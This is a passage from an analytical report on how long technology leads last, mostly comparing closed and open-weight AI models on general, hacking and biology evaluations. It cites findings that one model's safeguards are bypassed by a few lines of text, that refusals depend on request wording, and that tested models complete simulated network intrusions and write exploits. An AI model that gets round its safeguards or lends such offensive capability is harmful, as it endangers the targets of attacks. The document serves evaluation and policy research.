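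### Jet engines and chip-making machines

Some technologies take many years to match even when the follower can buy a sample. In the early 1990s China started buying Russian Su-27 fighters, which came with AL-31F engines that Chinese engineers could take apart. China had been developing an engine of the same class, the WS-10, since the 1980s, but it came into regular use in Chinese fighters only around 2010, about 25 years after the Russian engine entered service.

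China was not the second country to build such an engine, so this is a lead over one particular follower, not an imitation lag. But it shows how little a follower can learn from a finished product about how to make it. The turbine blades work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, with fine cooling channels inside. A laboratory can measure the shape and the alloy, but it can't determine from the blade the temperatures and timings that reliably produce a good one.

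Early jet engines were easier to copy. Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene engines to the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, and within a few years Soviet factories were producing copies for the MiG-15 fighter. The Nene was simpler, and Soviet industry already had most of the skills needed to build it.

Advanced chips show how much a lead can depend on a supplier. Manufacturers print the finest patterns with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC began mass production with these machines within about a year of each other, in 2018 and 2019. They could follow each other so closely because both bought the machines from the Dutch company ASML, which was still the only supplier in 2025. Chinese chipmakers couldn't buy the machines because the Dutch government didn't allow their export to China.

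### What makes a lead short or long

In *parallel development*, several organisations work toward the same thing before anyone has succeeded, so followers start earlier. The lag can then be almost zero even if the work takes a decade, as it did with drugs. Visible proof that something can be done also prompts followers to start, but only if they were holding back. Hiroshima led Stalin to turn a small atomic bomb project into a national priority, whereas a company with a drug already in human trials learns little from the approval of a rival's drug.

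Proof that a method works can also shorten a follower's work, because the follower doesn't have to spend years on methods that failed. This helps less when most of the time goes into building plants or acquiring *tacit know-how*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down.

Tacit know-how can slow followers even when nobody keeps secrets. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, studied three nineteenth-century episodes in which inventors freely shared improvements with their competitors. The old and new technologies coexisted for a decade or more. One common reason was that too few people knew how to build, install, run and maintain the new equipment. This evidence is about how slowly a technology was adopted, not how long a first rival took to appear, but a first rival also needs skilled people.

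Scarce equipment can stop being an obstacle all at once, because a chipmaker that gets permission to buy an ASML machine can skip the years of research behind it. Know-how takes longer to move unless the people who have it change employers. Agarwal and Gort gave such moves as one reason competitors entered markets faster.

Secrecy mainly delays rivals who wait for a product and then copy it. Banks would probably have gone longer without rivals copying their securities if the regulator hadn't made them publish the terms.

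The lag alone can't show whether a rival copied the first mover or was already working in parallel. Telling the two apart requires dates from inside the rival's project, such as when a drug first went into human trials or when a reactor first ran. Drug companies have to register many of those steps with regulators. Most of the dates from the Soviet atomic bomb project stayed secret for decades, which is partly why American intelligence was wrong by four years about when the first Soviet test would happen.

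## How many months do AI developers stay ahead on general capability?

AI companies announce their models and outsiders usually test them soon afterwards, so anyone can work out a matching lag without waiting decades for secret files to be declassified. This lag is the time from the date a leader first reached the follower's score to the follower's release date.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out on September 1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

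By December 3, Raschka's figure for the same model was 93 days. Neither model had changed, but another 29 days had passed and no open-weight model had done better than 337. The two figures measure different things:

**Lag at release** = follower's release date − date a leader first reached the follower's score

**Running lag** = today's date − date a leader first reached the best follower's score

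The lag at release, which measures how long a level of capability stayed out of public hands, remains 64 days. The running lag measures how dated the best downloadable model is. It grows by a day every day and drops only when a better follower arrives. The average running lag is therefore higher than the lag at release (about 78 days over the 29 days in this example).

Even the lag at release can understate how long defenders had to prepare. A new model usually passes several older levels at once, and the calculation uses only the highest of them, which a leader reached most recently. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But it also scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 148 days earlier, on June 9. If no other open-weight model reached Fable 5's level first, defenders may have had almost five months to prepare for a skill that first appeared in Fable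 5.

### Closed models against each other

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

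Companies overtake each other less often than the top model changes. In Epoch AI's list of scores and release dates, eight of the 17 changes were OpenAI replacing one of its own models. OpenAI held first place for seven months from April 2025. Google then led for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI returned to the top for six months, until Fable 5 came out in June 2026. By mid-September OpenAI was ahead again, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Fable 5.1 at 164, according to *Jaeho Lee*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's findings.

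Some changes of leader are also based on tiny differences in score. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, though each score was uncertain by several points either way.

A better measure of a company's lead is the time until a rival reaches the same score. Seven models took first place between August 2025 and April 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and rivals matched their scores in 23 to 126 days, with a median of 96. So the leading closed developers have recently matched each other in about three months.

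This measure has its own weakness in that it ignores near misses. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.06 in April 2025. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, reached 146.91 84 days later, but no rival's model reached 147.06 until Gemini 3 Pro, 216 days after o3. The 0.15-point difference between o3 and Grok 4 is unlikely to have affected what people could do with the models.

GPT-4's lead probably lasted so long for two reasons. The Decoder notes that GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out and that competition has since become much fiercer. The frontier was also moving more slowly. Epoch AI puts the pace at about 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before they answer, compared with 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. When all developers improve faster, a lead of the same number of points disappears sooner.

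### Open-weight models against closed ones

Before the index existed, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind closed ones, with a range of 5 to 22 months. In October 2025, it used the index and found an average lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), which it reported as around three. The average score gap was 7 points, but at times there was no gap. In the summer of 2024, for example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

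The May 2026 estimate of four months and 8 points is slightly higher than the October estimate, but the two can't show that the lag grew. Epoch AI had changed the calculation. The October figure averages the lag over different scores, using models from January 2023 onwards, while the May figure averages a running lag over each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The May figure also falls inside the October confidence interval.

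The May figure also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times, each time with a random redraw of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this lenient rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

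The generous rule is safer when planning for the spread of dangerous skills, because it gives the earliest date at which the follower might plausibly have caught up. Six months probably describes the scores more accurately.

The official American assessment also points to a lead of about six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined results on hacking, software, science and mathematics, and found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026.

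But other comparisons give different lags for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag of only 3.4 months on another Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, released two months earlier, and Opus 4.8, released three weeks earlier. On Epoch AI's scores, Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level, seven months before it.

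| Basis of comparison | Closed model at a similar level | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding only | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Up to 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI's scores | Gemini 3 Pro | About 7 months |

Z.ai's figure deserves less weight because a developer benefits from a flattering comparison. The three outside estimates still differ by a factor of two.

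### Home computers and Chinese models

Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming card dates from August 2025. Its newer scores allow a rough update. In April 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which fits on such a card when compressed. It scored 145 on the index, a level that o3 had passed almost exactly a year earlier. That gap is at the top of the earlier range, and compression probably makes the model slightly less capable.

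Chinese models lagged American models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that the lag ranged from four to 14 months. It has recently been near the low end of that range. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026, 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to reach K3's score.

The lag between Chinese and American models is different from the lag between open-weight and closed models, although the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. Chinese companies keep some models closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which in May 2026 scored higher than any open-weight model then available. Some American companies release weights. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, and Raschka found it 175 days behind the closed frontier. On December 3, the best American open-weight model trailed the best Chinese one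 by about three months.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people use. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on tests with public questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. The comparison measured about 110 lags, each being the time from when a closed model first crossed a given score to when an open-weight model crossed the same score. These scores were typically spaced five percentage points apart.

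The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models have tuned them more heavily to public benchmarks. One way this happens is *contamination*, in which the test questions or close copies get into a model's training data, and the model then does better on the test than on new problems of the same kind. A company can also train on similar exercises without using the questions themselves. Epoch AI gives this heavier tuning as a plausible reason its own figures may understate the gap.

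In CAISI's results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark that requires rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Contamination may not explain all of the difference between these gaps, because PortBench might also be a harder test, which would leave more room for a strong model to pull ahead. Both models scored above 90% on a public benchmark of graduate-level science questions, which left little room for a gap.

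Epoch AI also has its own test of whether models can follow how a piece of IKEA furniture fits together from photos. *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on this test, which covers only one narrow skill. That lag falls between the ranges for public and private benchmarks.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service, and use another company that hosts the model. If that company sets the model up badly, the model will score lower than it should. CAISI avoided this by downloading GLM-5.2, running it on its own servers, and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. Even on CAISI's servers, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommended lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5% to 10%.

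The private tests were not all completely private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the mathematics benchmarks among the 17, which could have helped its models reach a given score earlier. The lag of 8 to 10 months measured on private tests may therefore be somewhat too long. But tests whose questions developers haven't seen are closer to ordinary use than well-known public tests, so the true lag on new problems is probably longer than Epoch AI's four months.

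Another mistake is to measure a follower's lag from the closed model it most resembles rather than from the first closed model at that level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, argues that Kimi K3's benchmark results don't settle whether it had caught up with the American frontier, though at face value they seem to show that it had. On Epoch AI's scores, Kimi K3 was 133 days behind, because GPT-5.4 Pro had passed its score in March. Measuring from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored nearly the same as Kimi K3, would give a lag of only 49 days.

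Scores also change after publication. In Epoch AI's May data, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released three days earlier. In the September data, the gap was 10.7 points because new benchmark results had changed the estimates. In November, Epoch AI moved the index to a different statistical model, according to its *Our latest work*. Lags from different editions of the index are therefore hard to compare, even for the same models.

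These figures all leave out models that outsiders can't test. Epoch AI's September list has no score for Mythos Preview, although CAISI found the model at least as good as GPT-5.5 at software. If the index had included it, the closed frontier would probably have been higher in April 2026, and later open-weight models might have been further behind.

### Levels that nobody has matched yet

The best-known figures for open-weight models, such as Epoch AI's four months and Raschka's 93 days, are *backward-looking* lags. They measure how long an existing follower took to match a level that a leader had already reached. A government deciding what to do about today's best model needs a *forward-looking* lag, the time until a follower matches that model, which nobody can observe yet.

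The difference is easy to miss because people describe both in the same words. "Open-weight models are three months behind" can be misread as a prediction that they will match the current leader in three months. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's chart with a score of 368, and the best open-weight model had 337. The 93-day lag was for the score of 337, so it doesn't show when an open-weight model will reach 368, which might take weeks or a year.

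For closed models that took first place on the index, the table gives the time until an open-weight model scored at least as high. These waits have varied considerably, based on Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026.

| Closed model | Released | Open-weight match | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months |
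| GPT-5 | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None yet | Over 5 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | None yet | Over 3 months |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | None yet | Over 2 months |

These waits are mostly longer than the lags at release because they start from the leader's score and end only when the follower matches or beats it. A near miss can therefore add months, as it did with Grok 4.

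Dropping the last three rows would be misleading, because it would leave only one model from 2026 and suggest that waits had fallen to six months. In mid-August, less than eight months into the year, no 2026 model could have completed an eight-month wait. The drug approval data had the same problem with the newest classes.

One sensible way to deal with this is to include lags that haven't ended and treat their lengths so far as minimums. The other is to date each lag by when the follower caught up, as the comparison of 17 benchmarks did, so that recent lags have had as much time to finish as older ones. The second method allows a fair comparison between this year and last year, but it doesn't show how long others will take to match the current leader.

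A backward-looking lag is also slow to show that followers have stalled. If open-weight developers stopped making progress tomorrow, the running lag would rise by only 30 days over the next month, as it does between releases anyway. It would take several months to be confident that they had stalled.

### Is the gap narrowing?

The case that the lead is narrowing rests mostly on recent models. Of the five lags at release that Raschka gives, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days is the shortest. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model that attracted attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

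That is good evidence that open-weight models have become more useful, but weaker evidence that they are closer to the leader, because closed models improved over the same period.

By contrast, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider in May 2026 than in October 2025, though the change of method makes that doubtful. The comparison of 17 benchmarks is better evidence of widening. It found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had since grown on both public and private tests. The gap might also be expected to widen because most followers have far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

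The two main indexes differ even on the direction. The table compares Raschka's lags at release with those from Epoch AI's scores, using the date each developer published the weights.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Raschka | Epoch AI's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | 144 days |

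Between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, the lag fell by about a quarter on one index and more than quadrupled on the other. Much of this difference comes from which closed model DeepSeek-R1 is matched with. Raschka's 130 days are counted from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. On Epoch AI's scores, DeepSeek-R1 was a few points better than o1-preview, so the first closed model at its level was o1, released only 34 days before it. Such small score differences can easily change a trend based on a few famous releases.

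On Epoch AI's scores, five models that each became the best open-weight model between November 2025 and July 2026 had lags at release of 204, 173, 153, 210 and 144 days, or roughly five to seven months, with no clear trend. The lag most likely grew after early 2025 and then stayed fairly steady until the summer of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the start of a real narrowing, but it is a single release on a single index.

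The difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for the older kind of model, four months of progress added 2 points on the index. At 14 points a year, four months adds almost 5.

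## Are leads longer in hacking and biology?

A general index averages over coding, mathematics, science and other skills, so the lag in the few skills that worry governments could be longer or shorter than the index suggests. For hacking, most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, which is similar to the general lag or slightly longer. Almost no one has published an estimate of the lag for biology.

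### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed source on hacking. Its 70 short tasks span four levels of difficulty: 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten, and 8 require more than ten. GLM-5.2's four-month lag held at all four levels, whether AISI compared it with Opus 4.6 or with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This makes the result more convincing, because a model that had caught up only on the easy tasks could still have had a good average. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

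The open-weight models did worse on long attacks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish its 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Each model had ten attempts. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled at about the level of Opus 4.5, so its lag was almost seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag was therefore more than seven months on this attack, compared with five months on short tasks.

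The seven-month lag for GLM-5.2 is sensitive to small differences in performance. If GLM-5.2 had got slightly further than Opus 4.5, the first closed model at its level would have been Opus 4.6, and the lag would have been four months.

AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. That comparison relies on internal tests that AISI hasn't published in detail, and on only two open-weight models from 2026. But CAISI's results from late 2025 also point to a longer lag at that time. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Claude Opus 4, a closed model more than five months older, on both of CAISI's hacking tests.

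The same results show that a single test can mislead. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5% to Opus 4's 46.9% on one of the two tests, but 42.2% to Opus 4's 66.7% on the other.

AISI thinks its 2026 study slightly underestimates the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A determined attacker might tune the model or build better tools around it. Low prices also let attackers afford more attempts. A full-length run at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

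### Why other tests give other lags

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, using different tests. It combined them with a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model succeeds is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so it can compare models that took partly different tests. But the method assumes that hacking is one skill, and that a model with more of it will do better on every kind of hacking task. A model that is good at one part of hacking and poor at another gets a score in between.

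ExploitBench is a public test of how well models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It is built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

This is consistent with the four-month lag, because the difference between 21.4 and 57.2 is a gap in scores, not time, and the much stronger model was already two months old.

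Open-weight models were much closer to the leading models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that AI models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do.

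Recognising a flaw that has already been pointed out is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result doesn't rule out a lag in finding flaws. But an attacker usually has to both find a flaw and exploit it, and the lag in exploiting flaws is probably the greater limit.

*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, whose score of 160 falls between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI cautions that some scores come from only a few tests.

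This is a running lag, counted back from October, whereas AISI's four to seven months are lags at release. So the two estimates are closer than they look, and they don't show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October.

The Decoder reports another estimate, by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks in the spring of 2026 and found that the best open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed ones. Lyptus measured the length of the tasks a model can handle, based on how long they take a human. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

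| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months (running) |

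CAISI also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, such as filters that block requests, to measure what the models could do at their best. Ordinary users can't do that, so the published lags compare closed models in a form few people can use with open-weight models anyone can use. This is the right comparison for measuring an evaluation window.

The difference in access may also help explain why an open-weight model can lag further in hacking than in general ability. The Decoder suggests that a developer who trains a model on Claude's answers will get few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block most of them. The new model could then do well on ordinary benchmarks without being nearly as good at exploits. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the July 2026 results for Kimi K3, which was close to the frontier on general tests and well behind on exploits.

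### How long did Mythos Preview stay ahead?

Average lags are hardest to rely on when capabilities jump suddenly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on April 7, 2026. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was two to three months ahead.

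GPT-5.5 matched or beat Mythos Preview on some tests, and some people argued at the time that it had already caught up. On CAISI's set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 and Mythos Preview scored 65.6. But some of the early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests too easy to separate the two models. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, Mythos Preview solved the six longest of the short tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

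Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on harder tests. The finished version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second network, which no model had beaten before. In June, Epoch AI still rated Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

It is harder to say when a rival caught up on exploits. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the exploit benchmark in July, well above the 57.2% that CAISI had published for Mythos Preview earlier that month. The testers didn't name those models, so they may all have been Anthropic's own. The first rival with a higher published score is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released by mid-September. Epoch AI gives it 171 on the hacking index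 and Mythos Preview 165.

Anthropic's lead over other closed developers at writing exploits lasted more than two months but no more than about five. On easier tests, it lasted a few weeks at most.

Open-weight models took longer. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same tests. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

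However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had ever completed it. An attacker who can make ten attempts may care more about the best one than the average, at least against a network like this one, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. In a small company network with standard protections, including antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. When the models had to start from outside a similar network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though the two made similar progress on average.

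AISI ran too few attempts to rule out modest differences between the two models in either direction. Neither model could break into the third network, which was well secured and had no known weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run, so the closed frontier was already ahead of both models.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to its own users four and a half months later, and published the weights almost five months after Mythos 5's release. AISI therefore concludes that the lag has broadly held since July.

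AISI didn't run Mythos Preview on the new networks. But according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so a model that equals Mythos 5 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview. On that reasoning, an open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks just under seven months after partners received Mythos Preview. This lag is longer than the one for Mythos 5 because K3.1 Pro passed both models' levels at once and Mythos Preview came out earlier.

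There is no such evidence for exploits. GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, and AISI's December tests didn't cover exploit development. But a model doesn't have to match Mythos Preview to be dangerous. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

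### The forecasts from 2026

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, closed models following the old trend should have reached its level around November 2026. Open-weight models should have followed four to seven months later, between March and June 2027. On simulated networks, open-weight models reached that level in November 2026, at least four months early. Differences between the tests could explain part of that gap, because Epoch AI's index relies heavily on exploits. But the early arrival suggests that a big jump gives defenders less extra time than the old trend would imply, because followers speed up too.

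Freely available models had not yet closed the gap in June, when *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that they had, and that there was therefore little point in debating limits on Mythos. A few weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3 also fell far short of the leading models. Uren's argument looks much stronger for network attacks in November, but by then defenders had had Mythos Preview for seven months.

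Axios reported in June that Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, predicted the company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of 2026. Almost two months before that deadline, an open-weight model from a different company, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed Fable 5 on the general index that Raschka uses. Another Chinese company, 360 Technology, said in June that it had already built its own version of Mythos, but without outside tests, that announcement isn't evidence that its model matches Mythos.

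AISI now expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in hacking during 2027, according to Faisal. If they match GPT-6 Astra four to seven months after its release, that would happen in the first half of the year, perhaps as early as January. But Astra could turn out to be another jump that takes longer to match.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A lag also depends on what the follower wants to release. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from its reinforcement learning environments, where the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Moonshot kept the general coding material, and said it didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

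The cuts lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the model would otherwise have made.

The other five sixths of the gain remained, most likely because hacking draws on general skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more training of this later kind, across hundreds of subjects. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, using software tools and sticking with a long task will also get better at breaking into computers, even without practising it. A developer would probably have to give up some coding ability to remove much more of the hacking ability, and many customers pay for coding.

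Moonshot's filtering therefore probably made the hacking lag a little longer. AISI's tests can't show by how much, because AISI didn't test an unfiltered version. Someone who downloads the weights could also retrain the model on hacking data, which would end the extra lag.

Moonshot's stated limit also rises as closed models improve, because it rules out releasing the weights of a model whose capabilities go beyond those of any existing model, open or closed.

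Government rules might make such cuts more common. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover published weights, other Chinese developers may have to filter their models too.

### Biology

Biology has no equivalent of AISI's 70 tasks, with a dated series of closed models to compare against. The closest is a test of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. A rough figure for one model can't show whether the lag in biology is growing or shrinking, or even whether it is longer than the lag in hacking.

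Science benchmarks are a poor measure of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. On Olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% in CAISI's tests, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and Mythos Preview 83%. The gap is much smaller than the one on exploits, but these scores combine three sciences, so they don't show the gap in biology alone.

Data on biology are probably scarce because the tests are harder to run. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, so a laboratory can run the same hacking test on every new model. Experts have to check biological advice, and finding out whether it would work in practice takes experiments. Publishing detailed questions and results might also help would-be attackers choose a model.

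The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than the lag in hacking. It could be longer if closed developers block dangerous biology answers as they block advanced hacking, because followers that train on closed models' answers would miss them. It could be shorter because much of biology is knowledge already in textbooks and papers, where open-weight models are close to the frontier, while hacking improves with practice on long tasks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. Until someone publishes better measurements, planners have no good reason to assume that leads in biology last longer than the few months seen elsewhere.

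### How often do open-weight models refuse?

In biology, there is more evidence on what open-weight models will answer than on what they can do. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. It answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks it was given, including those with both peaceful and harmful uses.

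In hacking, refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated bad intent. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro follows the same pattern. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or computer attacks, but that its safeguards were very easy to bypass. In AISI's simulated networks, it refused nothing, so the testers didn't have to bypass its safeguards.

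## Why are AI leads short, and what could change their length?

Open-weight models have mostly matched closed ones within four to seven months, and leading closed developers have matched each other in about three months. In other industries, copying a major innovation usually took years. AI leads may be shorter because AI is unusually easy to copy, or because AI models take less time to build, so copies take less time too.

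Across the 48 products that Mansfield and colleagues studied, imitators took about 70% as long as innovators. Applying that ratio to AI is a rough test, and it requires knowing how long a model takes to develop. Epoch AI uses three months as a round number for one training run. The full development time must be longer, because Mansfield's measure also covers the research before that and the work of getting a product ready to sell. The table applies the ratio to several development times. All but the first are assumptions, and in every row the follower starts on the day the leader's model comes out.

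| Assumed development time | Lag at 70% | Lag at 40% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
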